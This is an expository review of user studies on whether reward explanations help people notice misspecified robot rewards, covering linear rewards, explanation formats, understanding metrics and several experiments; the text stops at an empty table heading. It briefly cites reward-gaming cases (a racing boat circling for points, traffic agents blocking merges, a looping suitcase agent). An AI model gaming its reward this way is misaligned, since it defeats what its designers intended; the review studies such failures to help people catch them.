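# User studies on whether reward explanations help people detect misspecified robot rewards

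## What a robot's reward is and how it can be explained

A robot that plans its own movements usually chooses them to maximize a number calculated by its reward function. People who write or teach reward functions often get them wrong, because it is hard to express exactly what they want in numbers. A reward explanation shows a person what the reward function contains. It may be a list of weights, a chart, or a few clips of the behaviour the function leads to. It should let the person predict what the robot will do, correct the robot, or notice that the reward function is wrong. Since the late 2010s, researchers in robotics and explainable AI have tested such explanations on people, mostly with small groups and simple tasks such as carrying a cup, crossing a grid, or merging a simulated car.

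### The linear reward

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At every moment the world is in some state, such as the positions of an arm, a cup and a laptop. The agent (the robot, or a program in a simulation) takes an action, and the world moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a run, so an agent following it will pass through a low-reward state if later rewards make up for it.

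Most research on explaining rewards to people uses a linear reward:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each φ is a feature, a measurable aspect of the situation such as distance to a laptop. Each w is a weight, which sets how much that feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. Multiplying each feature's total along a trajectory by its weight and summing the results gives the trajectory's score. Doubling every weight does not change which trajectory scores highest, so the trade-offs depend only on the ratios between weights.

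A linear reward can represent any reward function because its features can be as complicated as one likes, as Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) note in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*. This flexibility doesn't make the reward easier to explain, since a person learns nothing from a weight without understanding the feature it applies to.

### How rewards go wrong

A reward function is misspecified when the behaviour that scores best under it is not what the person intended. People write many rewards by hand, and the simplest mistake is to leave something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for keeping to dirt paths instead of grass. She doesn't think of lava, and her test scenes contain none, so the robot behaves in them just as it would if her reward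 penalised lava. Her tests therefore don't reveal the omission, and the robot later drives into lava.

People also make mistakes when they design rewards by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts at work and found that they tended to judge each pairing of state and action separately. But the learning algorithm maximises the total reward over time, so a bonus that looks sensible for one step can end up rewarding absurd behaviour as it accumulates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that circled in place collecting points and never won the race.

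A reward can also include all the right considerations but weight them wrongly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) call this misweighting in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They distinguish it from ontological errors, where the designer picks the wrong measure for the right concept (average speed instead of commute time), and errors of scope, where the designer measures only part of what matters (highways but not local streets). Of the nine wrong rewards they built in simulation, five lowered the true reward. In their traffic simulation, penalising lane changes too lightly did harm, but penalising acceleration too lightly did not. The harm also depended on the agent's ability. When the reward was average speed, small neural networks merged cars onto a highway more or less properly, but larger ones learned to stop the merging cars, which kept the highway fast and left passengers stuck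 on the ramp. So a person who spots a wrong number in a reward still has to work out whether it does any harm.

The alternative to writing a reward is to have the robot learn one from demonstrations. The algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrated trajectories score well. This fails when a demonstration never exercises a feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so that the cup passes a laptop at all sorts of distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was just busy with the cup. In their model the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

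exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where βᵢ stands for the attention the person paid to feature i. Attention and weight enter only as a product. If βᵢ is close to zero, every value of wᵢ fits the data equally well, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not help.

The missing-feature problem also affects physical corrections. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which a woman pushes a robot arm because she wants it farther from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. A standard learning method will then account for her push by changing the weight on some other feature, which she never meant to change.

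Comparisons are the third common source. The person sees two trajectories and picks one, and the algorithm assumes that the chance of picking A over B is

exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

A comparison depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' total rewards. Two trajectories with the same laptop distance therefore give no information about the laptop's weight, however many people compare them. Chance correlations can also make the learned reward wrong. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that learned rewards come to depend on features that merely accompany what people prefer. Irrelevant features, noisy choices and a partial view of the state all made this worse.

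### An invented example: the coffee robot

In this example, which uses the setting of Merker and colleagues with made-up numbers, a robot carries coffee across a table. Its reward gives uprightness a weight of 1, closeness to the table 0.5, and distance from a laptop 0. The owner agrees with the first two weights but would give distance from the laptop 0.8. The robot can take two paths. Higher feature values mean more upright, closer to the table and farther from the laptop.

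| | Uprightness | Closeness to table | Distance from laptop | Robot's total | Owner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 10 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 15.6 |
| Path B | 10 | 6 | 7 | 13 | 18.6 |

For path A, the robot's sum is 10 + 4 + 0 = 14 and the owner's is 10 + 4 + 1.6 = 15.6. For path B, the robot's sum is 10 + 3 + 0 = 13 and the owner's is 10 + 3 + 5.6 = 18.6. The robot takes path A, which the owner likes less.

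If the laptop is moved so that both paths pass it at a distance of 5, the robot's totals are still 14 and 13, but the owner's become 18 and 17. The owner now also prefers A, so the robot appears to behave perfectly. The same happens at any shared distance, because the owner's total is the robot's total plus 0.8 times the laptop distance, and adding the same amount to both totals doesn't change their order. The error can also stay hidden when the distances differ. The robot's reward favours A by one point, so the owner prefers B only when B is more than 1.25 units farther from the laptop than A.

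Huang and colleagues make the same observation about driving. A self-driving car alone on a highway stays in its lane at the speed limit whether its reward favours safety or speed. When it has to merge into a lane with another car in it, its behaviour shows how the reward trades one off against the other.

### Six ways to explain a reward

The owner could watch the robot for weeks without learning about the zero weight. A printed list of the weights would show it at once, though the owner would still have to recognise it as a mistake. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) classifies ways to show people a reward. Feature-space explanations show features and their weights, in full, in part or grouped. Policy-space explanations show behaviour, or the value the agent expects from its actions. Sanneman and Shah wrote the paper before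 running their experiment, so the strengths and weaknesses they give are expectations, which a comparison published in 2022 tested.

Showing the **full weights** is the most direct and complete option. It works less well when there are many features to keep in mind, and it may be impossible when the features come from a deep neural network and mean nothing to a reader. Even someone who understands every weight may still be unable to work out what the robot will do.

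A **feature subset** shows only some features with their weights, typically the most important ones. This gives people less to read, but it can hide errors. If the display ranks features by the size of their weights, it will leave out any feature whose weight is wrongly near zero, such as the laptop in the coffee robot example.

An **abstraction** groups several features or states into one simpler category. For example, distances to a laptop, a bowl and a fork might be grouped as "keeping clear of objects". Sanneman and Shah expected this to help when features are numerous or hard to interpret. However, grouping loses detail, so a reasonable weight on the group can hide a weight of zero on one of its features. Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), which reports later experiments, found abstractions promising but dependent on choosing groupings that suit the task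 and the user.

**Demonstrations** show the robot's best trajectory, and perhaps its worst. They don't need readable features, and viewers don't have to predict behaviour from weights. But viewers do have to infer the trade-offs from the behaviour, which they can't do if the scene is badly chosen. Huang and colleagues therefore picked scenes for how much they would reveal, but still assumed that viewers knew which features were relevant, which isn't true of an owner who has never thought about the laptop.

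A **policy summary** collects moments from many situations, which helps when there are too many states for one or two trajectories to represent. The version that Sanneman and Shah planned to use selects moments in which the best and worst actions have very different Q-values. A Q-value is the total reward expected if the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. This selection method is awkward for error detection because the Q-values come from the reward under suspicion. Under the coffee robot's reward, for example, a near miss with the laptop does not count as an important moment.

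**Reward decomposition** splits each Q-value by the parts of the reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the parts c

An ordinary Q-value combines all parts of the reward into one number, which hides the reasons for and against an action, according to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). Reward bars show the Q-value split into these parts, with one bar for each, so a part that the designer forgot has no bar. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed such bars to non-experts in a 124-person study of a simple strategy game. The bars explain one decision at a time, and according to *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using them to compare two actions may explain less as the number of parts grows.

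Overall, Sanneman and Shah expected feature-space explanations to do better in simple settings and policy-space explanations in complex ones. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers, found no agreed classification, and sorted methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a stretch of behaviour or a single action. This classification puts policy summaries and reward decomposition in separate groups. The 2021 division into feature-space and policy-space explanations is more useful for studying wrong rewards, because it distinguishes showing people the reward's numbers from showing them the behaviour those numbers produce.

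### What it takes to notice an error

To notice that a reward is wrong, a person has to know what they want, understand what the agent is rewarded for, and compare the two. An explanation directly helps only with the second step.

Sanneman writes that both experts and non-experts often find it difficult or impossible to list their objectives completely and accurately. *Goal Alignment (2023)* adds that stating an objective well depends on understanding what the robot can do and foreseeing the plans it might come up with. For example, the coffee robot's owner may have no preference about whether it carries cups over laptops until they first see it do so.

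*Value Alignment Verification (2020)* formalizes the comparison by defining a robot as aligned with a person in a given environment if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward is also optimal under the person's. The coffee robot fails this test in the scene in the table but passes when the same two paths are equally far from the laptop. A robot can pass even if its weights differ from the person's. If the robot's weight for closeness to the table had been 0.6 instead of 0.5, an owner checking the list might have objected to the difference, even though it would not have changed the robot's choice in either scene.

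Most user studies test only how well people understand an agent's reward. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, note that the same measures can show how close an agent's learned reward comes to a person's own, or how close a person's understanding comes to the agent's reward. They use the measures for the second purpose. Their participants, who had no preferences of their own for the reward to violate, saw explanations of rewards that the experimenters had assigned to grid squares and colours, then ranked features and drew the best path.

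Studies in which people correct a robot come closer to the full task, but they too tend to tell participants what the objectives are. Merker and colleagues told their 12 participants all four objectives at the start, including staying away from the laptop, and repeated them before each condition. This design is sound for their purpose, which was to isolate the effect of directing people's attention. *Asking Smarter Questions*, the follow-up by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), also had 12 participants and stated the objectives in every condition. Neither experiment can show whether an owner would have thought of the laptop unprompted.

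## How studies measure understanding of a reward

Researchers can't observe what a person has understood about a reward, so they set a task and score the answer. The choice of task matters because someone can do perfectly on one and fail another after seeing the same explanation. Sanneman and Shah (2021) proposed four tasks: free response, feature sub-selection, preference elicitation and best demonstration.

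### The four tasks

In free response, the person describes the reward in their own words. The question doesn't hint at the answer, so a person who has never considered the laptop will leave it out. But researchers have to interpret the text before they can score it.

In feature sub-selection, the person picks from a list of candidate features the ones that matter to the agent. A simple score for either task is the overlap between the features the person names, F_H, and the features in the agent's reward, F_A:

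|F_H ∩ F_A| / |F_H ∪ F_A|

The score is the number of features that are both in the agent's reward and ticked by the person, divided by the number that are in the reward, ticked, or both. Ticking every box therefore doesn't guarantee a high score. If the agent's reward has three features and the person ticks all ten on the list, the score is 0.3.

In preference elicitation, the person sees alternative behaviours and picks the one the agent's reward favours. The natural score is the number of correct choices divided by the number of questions, so guessing between two options earns about 0.5. As with the comparisons that robots learn from, each pair has to differ in the feature that the question is about. (The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), also compares orderings of behaviour, but uses them to judge the reward function against the person.)

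In best demonstration, the person draws or performs the trajectory they think the agent's reward favours most. The researcher adds up the agent's reward along it. The 2021 score amounted to

R(ξ_H) / R(ξ*)

where ξ_H is the person's trajectory, ξ* is the best possible one, and R gives a trajectory's total under the agent's reward. Sanneman and Shah went on to use a suite of such assessments in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), where understanding fell as the number of features rose.

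### The revised formulas

Sanneman and colleagues used two measures in their 2023 experiments, one for features and one for behaviour. For feature ranking, the person puts a given list of features in order of importance. The researchers then break that order, and the agent's true order, into pairwise comparisons:

FR = |W_H ∩ W_GT| / |W_H ∪ W_GT|

W_H is the set of comparisons implied by the person's ranking, and W_GT ("ground truth") is the set implied by the agent's weights. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, which implies that A outranks B, A outranks C, and B outranks C. A person who answers A, C, B agrees on the first two comparisons but puts C above B. The two sets share two comparisons and contain four distinct comparisons in total, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5.

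That 0.5 is only slightly above chance. Someone who orders three features at random will average 0.4, because the six possible orders score 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. A ranking also ignores how far apart the weights are. If it uses only their magnitudes, as the definition suggests, a person could believe that the robot seeks out laptops when it actually avoids them, without losing any points.

The revised best demonstration brings in the worst possible trajectory, ξ⁻:

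BD = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / (R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻))

If the best possible total is 10, the worst is −10 and the person's path earns 6, the person has lost 4 out of a possible 20, so the score is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. The 2021 formula doesn't use the worst total and gives 6/10 = 0.6.

Many rewards consist mostly of penalties, so even the best path may have a negative total. If the best path earns −2 and the person's path earns −4, the older formula gives 2, which is higher than a perfect score. The revised formula fixes this by always giving a score between 0 and 1, but that score depends heavily on how bad the worst path is. Changing the worst path's total from −10 to −90, for example, can raise a person's score from 0.8 to 0.96 even though they drew the same path. For the coffee robot, whose only two paths earn 14 and 13, choosing the lesser path scores 0.93 under the older formula and 0 under the revised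 one. Scores from different tasks are therefore hard to compare, even when the formula is the same.

### Feature alignment and policy alignment

Sanneman and colleagues point out that few measures of how well people understand AI systems had been validated in experiments with people. Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, set out to validate measures of reward understanding. Sanneman's thesis describes the method as a human-subject experiment followed by a factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together. The analysis found two groups, which suggests that the measures capture more than one ability. The first is feature alignment, or how closely the person's features and weights match the agent's, which feature ranking measures. The second is policy alignment, or how closely the behaviour the person would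 choose matches the agent's, which best demonstration measures.

The coffee robot is an example of how the two can differ. Its weights are 1 for uprightness, 0.5 for closeness to the table and 0 for distance from the laptop, and it takes path A. Suppose Ana and Ben each see an explanation and form different beliefs about those weights.

| | Believed weights (upright, table, laptop) | Total for path A | Total for path B | Feature ranking | Best demonstration |
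|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 0.5, 0.3 | 14.6 | 15.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.1, 1, 0.3 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

Ana ranks the features in exactly the right order, but she gives the laptop enough weight that she picks path B. Ben gets the order badly wrong and still picks path A. His worst mistake, about uprightness, doesn't affect his choice because both paths are equally upright.

Ben could get lucky because, as *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) points out, many sets of parameters give the same reward and many rewards give the same behaviour. *Value Alignment Verification* gives an extreme case, a reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under it, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

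Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, examined the same problem for rewards that robots learn. They simulated a vehicle whose user cares equally about short and smooth paths (weights of 0.5 and 0.5), and compared two estimates equally far from the true weights, 0.4/0.6 and 0.6/0.4. On one route, the 0.4/0.6 estimate lost 0.08 of reward and the 0.6/0.4 estimate lost 0.52. On another, the 0.4/0.6 estimate lost 0.17 and the 0.6/0.4 estimate lost nothing. They also proved that unless the estimated weights match the true weights exactly, the loss has no upper limit, however close the weights are.

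These cases could be unrepresentative, so the researchers also drew weights at random for three robot planning problems. The average correlation between closeness of weights and reward earned was only 0.41 to 0.45. Good behaviour on one task also did not reliably predict good behaviour on another, with average correlations of 0.44, 0.48 and 0.80 for the three problems. No people took part, but a person's belief about a robot's weights is also an estimate, and the mathematics is the same whoever holds it. A high best demonstration score on a single map is therefore fairly weak evidence that the person could predict the robot elsewhere.

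Human participants introduce other difficulties besides that of turning weights into a path. Someone may copy a path they have just watched without knowing why it is good. In experiments by Sanneman and colleagues, participants who saw explanations that preserved more of the reward ranked features better in both a grid task and a colour task, but gave better demonstrations only in the grid task. The researchers suspect that the colour task's more complicated displays caused the difference.

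### Detecting a wrong reward

Someone who learns the coffee robot's weights exactly and draws path A gets a perfect score on both measures, even if she never notices that the laptop's weight of zero is a mistake. This is because both formulas compare her answers with the robot's reward, not with what she wants.

To measure detection, researchers have to ask participants whether a reward is right, and include both faulty and sound rewards. If the rewards are all faulty or all sound, a participant can get a perfect score by giving the same answer every time.

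Overall accuracy can hide how often a participant misses faulty rewards. Suppose a participant judges 20 rewards, half of them faulty, and passes 9 of the 10 sound ones but catches only 3 of the 10 faulty ones. The participant's accuracy is 60% (12 of 20), even though they passed 7 of the 10 faulty rewards.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study this kind of judgement, keeps the two kinds of answer apart. A hit is a faulty reward that the participant calls faulty, and a false alarm is a sound reward that the participant calls faulty. Here the hit rate is 0.3 and the false alarm rate is 0.1. The theory assumes that each reward arouses some amount of suspicion, that faulty rewards arouse more on average, and that the person objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds, the distance between the two averages,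 in standard deviations, is the person's sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. In this case d′ = z(0.3) − z(0.1) ≈ −0.52 + 1.28 = 0.76. A person who can't tell the two kinds apart at all has a d′ of 0.

The formula separates a participant's ability to distinguish faulty and sound rewards from their reluctance to call a reward faulty. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, this participant would catch about 65% of the faulty rewards and wrongly reject about 35% of the sound ones. So reluctance explains a good part of the missed faults, but without it the participant would raise many more false alarms. An explanation that only made people more suspicious would raise the hit rate without changing d′.

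Accuracy misleads even more when faults are rare. If one reward in ten is faulty, the same participant would be right 84% of the time, while someone who approved every reward without looking would be right 90%. Small samples of items also make the hit rate unreliable, because with ten faulty rewards, one lucky guess raises it by ten percentage points.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is useful to count false alarms. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. Their 100 participants saw an explanation of an agent's decision and chose which of the four goals it was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the explanation was a sentence describing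 the agent's next action, participants recognised the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but they also answered "survive" about a third of the time when they saw one of the other agents. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots than to lose, though they call for more research. If they are right, people looking for a badly misspecified reward would have to overcome the same preference.

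### Calibration

Confidence matters because a person who is unsure can ask for help or run another test. Someone is well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right. If only half of those answers are right, they are overconfident. Towers and colleagues recorded confidence on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". The points don't stand for exact probabilities, but accuracy should at least rise with confidence. The table gives the results for the next-action sentence and for a video of the agent in a similar situation from its training.

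| Stated confidence | Correct with video | Correct with next-action sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unconfident | 80.0% of 5 answers | 55.6% of 9 answers |
| Unconfident | 31.2% of 32 | 28.6% of 42 |
| Neutral | 48.9% of 92 | 28.7% of 129 |
| Confident | 55.9% of 213 | 29.7% of 172 |
| Very confident | 60.3% of 58 | 20.8% of 48 |

With the video, more confident answers were more often correct, excluding the five answers at the bottom of the confidence scale. Still, very confident answers were wrong two times in five. With the next-action sentence, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. Participants were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers and got about 28% of those right, barely more than by guessing.

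### Workload

Two explanations can lead people to equally good answers but differ in how much effort they take to understand. Sanneman and colleagues define workload as the relation between the mental resources a task demands and those the person has available. If an explanation contains too much information, people may take in only part of it or give up on it. The effect of explanations on workload isn't settled. Some of the studies Sanneman and colleagues review found that extra information reduced workload, some found that it increased workload, and others found little change.

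Studies usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After finishing a task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how well they think they did, effort, and frustration. Researchers often combine the ratings into one number. In the experiments by Sanneman and colleagues, participants answered the six questions after each scenario, along with the feature-ranking and best-demonstration tasks, so the researchers could see how much workload came with an increase in understanding.

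NASA-TLX is a self-report, and people may misjudge their own effort. One alternative is to give them a secondary task and measure how much their performance drops. Another is to record heart rate, skin responses or eye movements, which is more intrusive and harder to do outside a laboratory. Response time is the easiest to collect, but Gyevnar and Towers (2025) warn in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that it is very noisy.

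### Should studies ask people what they think of an explanation?

Many studies of explanations ask participants only whether they found them clear, helpful or satisfying. Gyevnar and Towers object that these ratings record opinions, and that researchers often claim success from them without checking whether anyone could use the explanation. They add that ratings may depend on how the question is worded and who answers it. They prefer to measure whether an explanation changes what people can do, such as whether they can predict the agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or work out what change in the situation would make it act differently.

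In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, participants' ratings of the explanations did not match their accuracy. They rated the video and the next-action sentence almost equally for helping them understand the agent's goal, at 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5, but their accuracy was 53.0% with the video and 28.7% with the sentence. A forecast of the agent's future rewards got the lowest rating, 3.01, but the second-highest accuracy, 34.9%. That accuracy may overstate how well participants understood the goal, because most of the forecast's advantage came from the agent that was trying to lose, which they could identify just by seeing that its rewards were negative.

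An objective score can therefore also mislead if the task has a shortcut. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a condition without an explanation, to show how well people do by guessing or relying on prior assumptions. They suggest that a plain description of the agent's next action could serve as this baseline, and the 28.7% in the Ms. Pac-Man study can fairly be read that way. However, their list of measures for debugging includes no task that requires people to judge whether the agent is pursuing the right thing. Every task on it concerns what the agent will do or what it is pursuing.

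There are still good reasons to collect ratings. People may refuse to use an explanation they dislike, even if it works well in a test. Some questionnaires also track performance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes one whose scores correlated with measures of how well people and agents worked together. Gyevnar and Towers also want to keep ratings because comparing them with accuracy exposes false beliefs. A person who wrongly feels certain they understand an agent may be worse off than someone who never saw an explanation.

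## Showing people the reward weights

In 2021 Sanneman and Shah worried that a full list of reward weights could overload people and still leave them unable to predict the robot's behaviour. Later experiments confirmed that full lists are demanding, but people understood more from them than from most alternatives. How well people can predict the behaviour from the weights depends heavily on the task.

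### More features, more work

Sanneman and Shah, in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compared a broad range of explanations while varying the number of features in the reward. Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, reports that the experiments used a setting with waypoints and a grid world. Participants took the kinds of tests that Sanneman and Shah had proposed in 2021.

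Participants' workload rose and their understanding fell as the reward gained features. Direct information about the reward worked well at every level of complexity, but explanations that gave all or nearly all of the reward were associated with higher workload. Abstractions, which the researchers grouped by hand, supported understanding better than everything except direct information. When the reward had many features, abstractions were also associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants.

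Showing people the reward weights probably does well partly because of how the studies test understanding. When asked which features matter, people who have just read the weights can answer from memory, while people who have watched clips of the agent have to infer the answer. Asking people to choose between behaviours is a fairer test, because those who read the weights also have to make some inferences.

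The best explanation depends on how much attention the reader can spare. An engineer who checks a reward once, before the robot leaves the workshop, can spend an hour on the full list of weights and has good reason to, because a wrong weight is visible there but may not be in a summary. Someone who supervises the robot while doing another job may take in more from a summary with four categories than from a list of twenty numbers.

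### Choosing the groups

Sanneman's thesis stresses the choice of grouping, which can matter a lot. Suppose, in an invented extension of the coffee robot example, that the robot's reward gives these weights to keeping its distance from four objects: laptop 0.8, phone 0.7, bowl 0.1, and fork 0.1. A chart could average these weights in two ways.

| Grouping | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
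| By kind | Electronics (laptop, phone): 0.75 | Tableware (bowl, fork): 0.1 |
| By place | Left side (laptop, bowl): 0.45 | Right side (phone, fork): 0.4 |

Both charts have two bars and take about the same effort to read. A person could predict fairly well from the first chart that the robot will swerve around the phone and brush past the fork. The second chart makes the robot look almost indifferent between the two sides of the table, and a person could not tell from it that the robot treats the phone and the fork differently. But the second chart might be more useful to someone who only wants to know on which side to leave a clear path.

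In the 2022 experiments, researchers who knew the rewards and the tasks chose the groups, so the good results for abstractions come from groupings made by well-informed people. A designer who misunderstands what users care about could produce much worse groupings.

### Busy people and teams of robots

The thesis experiments varied task complexity and team complexity as well as the number of features. Task complexity is Sanneman's term for the number of tasks a person had to do when the explanation arrived, and team complexity is the number of agents sharing the work. The trade-off between complete information and workload appeared across all the experiments.

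Theory suggests that a person's other tasks matter. Sanneman and colleagues describe a human-factors model in which people have separate pools of mental resources. The pools differ in how information reaches the person, how the brain encodes it, the stage of processing and the kind of response. Two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same pool. If the model is right, a bar chart of weights is a poor choice for someone already watching a camera feed, and a short spoken explanation might interfere less.

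Less intuitively, participants rated scenarios with more agents more favourably than scenarios with fewer. Sanneman suggests that several simple, independent plans may be easier to interpret than a few complicated ones. For example, three robots that each carry one item by a short route might be easier to follow than one robot that makes a long tour of the kitchen. However, these ratings are better evidence of which arrangement people like than of whether they would spot a robot with a bad reward.

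### Did weights fail in complex settings?

The 2022 results went against Sanneman and Shah's 2021 prediction that policy-space explanations would do better in complex settings. The two most effective approaches, direct information and abstractions, are both feature-space explanations, and direct information stayed effective as the reward function grew. Lee reports that direct information also beat Highlights, a policy summary that picks moments by their Q-values.

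The 2022 experiments made the setting more complex by adding features, but even a short list of weights can be hard to use if the features interact so that the reader has to do a lot of calculation to get from weights to behaviour. For example, a robot might lose 1 point for every step on foot and 0.4 for every step on a skateboard, with the goal 10 steps away. If the skateboard is 3 steps away and the goal is 9 steps from there, the robot would lose 3 + 3.6 = 6.6 points by fetching it and 10 by walking, so it should fetch the skateboard. If the skateboard is 7 steps away and still 9 from the goal, fetching it would lose the robot 10.6 points, so it should walk. The two weights are easy to remember, but a reader can't use them to predict what the robot will do without measuring the distances on the map.

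Lee tested weights in a setting of this kind, with 204 people recruited online. Of these, 68 saw the weights as a bar graph with the numbers printed, which stayed on screen throughout so that nobody had to memorise them. They drew the robot's best path on six new maps in each of two small grid worlds. In the delivery world, the robot had to deal with mud and a recharging point. In the skateboard world, it could ride a skateboard or follow a favoured path. Each reward had only three features, including a penalty for every action. Abstract shapes stood in for the objects so that participants couldn't rely on common sense about things like mud.

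Lee scored each answer by its regret, the reward of the best path minus the reward of the participant's path, so lower is better. Participants who saw only the weights averaged a regret of 0.25 in the delivery world and 1.07 in the skateboard world. A second group, who learned from demonstrations with practice questions and feedback, averaged 0.16 and 0.33. The difference was clear in the skateboard world but not statistically significant in the delivery world.

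This result supports the 2021 prediction if "complex" refers to the work of turning weights into behaviour. But the comparison may exaggerate the failure, because the weights-only group went straight from a page of information to the test, while the others had a whole course of teaching first. Part of the gap could come from practice at solving the maps, which would help whatever explanation people received. A fairer comparison would give the weights-only group practice maps too.

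A third group received both the weights and the teaching. Their average regret over the two worlds was 0.22, compared with 0.24 for teaching alone, which was not a significant difference. So the weights added little to people's ability to predict the robot once they had practised.

The people who saw only the weights did not seem to realise how badly they were doing. Before the test, they rated their understanding at 4.15 out of 5 in the delivery world and 4.28 in the skateboard world, where their regret was four times as high. They also found their explanation easier to use than the other groups found theirs. Lee suggests that such people may stop learning too early. An exact number is easy to read, and a reader can mistake that ease for knowing what the robot will do.

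### Reading a table of scores

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether people who were not AI experts could read a reward presented as a table of scores. It compared this with a goal, a list of facts that should be true when the agent finishes, such as a suitcase being in the right place. The researchers expected goals to be easier to read.

The table, or score matrix, has a cell for every pairing of a fact with an action. In one example, the agent gets 50 points if it ends the task while it is holding the suitcase. The score for an action is the sum of its cells for all the facts that are true at that moment:

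R(s, a) = Σ R(f, a), summed over the facts f that are true in state s

The reward is again linear, with features that are either 1 or 0 and a separate set of weights for each action. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1, so points are worth more the sooner the agent earns them.

The three domains were a robot moving a suitcase around a small workspace, a robot stacking blocks on a table, and a self-driving car that had to collect and drop off a passenger without running out of charge. Each domain had six or seven facts and four or five actions, so a table had between 24 and 35 cells. Every action had a single, certain outcome.

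Fifteen people took the prediction test. For each format, they first watched an example, which for rewards showed the points adding up as the agent acted. Then they saw a goal or a reward table and chose which of three videos matched it. Everyone did this for all three domains in both formats. They chose correctly in 42 of 45 answers with goals (93.33%) and 41 of 45 with rewards (91.11%), compared with 33% expected from guessing.

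A difference of one answer is no evidence that goals are easier to interpret, and only weak evidence that the two are equal. Both scores were so close to the maximum that the test had little chance of showing a difference, and a real gap of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed in a sample this small. The participants were also not all complete beginners, since nine of the fifteen had taken a computer science course and four had taken one in AI.

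Reading the tables was not much more work than reading the goals. On the NASA-TLX scale for mental demand, which ran from 0 to 20, participants rated rewards 7.0 and goals 6.3, and they took about 91 seconds with rewards and 83 with goals. Neither difference was significant. Participants rated effort higher for rewards (6.8 against 5.8), and this difference was barely significant. But Rani and colleagues tested six scales and analysed the 45 answers as if each came from a different person, so this result could well be chance. Still, thirteen of the fifteen participants said goals made the behaviour easier to predict, and twelve found them more intuitive.

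This is the best evidence that ordinary people can read a small reward function, but it doesn't show whether they can tell when one is wrong. Every table in the test correctly described one of the videos, and participants only had to identify which one, not judge whether the agent should behave that way.

The choice of three videos also made the inference easier, because a reader may need just one or two cells to rule out the wrong ones. And the researchers kept to settings in which the agent could not get stuck in a loop, which excludes some of the mistakes that are hardest to see in a table. Suppose someone awards 20 points for putting the suitcase down at its destination and 50 for ending the task once it is there. Each score looks sensible by itself. With γ = 0.9, an agent about to put the suitcase down can do so and then leave, which earns

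20 + 0.9 × 50 = 65

Or it can put the suitcase down, pick it up and put it down again for ever, which earns

20 + 0.9² × 20 + 0.9⁴ × 20 + … = 20 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 105

To foresee that the agent will never leave, a reader has to think about whole sequences of actions, which even the experts in the study by Booth and colleagues tended not to do.

### Writing the table

Rani and colleagues gave another fifteen people the reverse task. These participants watched a video of the agent, then wrote a goal and, separately, a table of scores that would make it behave that way. The researchers marked a table correct if the best policy under it reproduced the video. They marked a goal by comparing it with the correct list of facts, and accepted extra facts that were true at the end. Two smaller follow-ups changed parts of the task.

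| Task | People | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards | Mental demand, goals / rewards | Seconds taken, goals / rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
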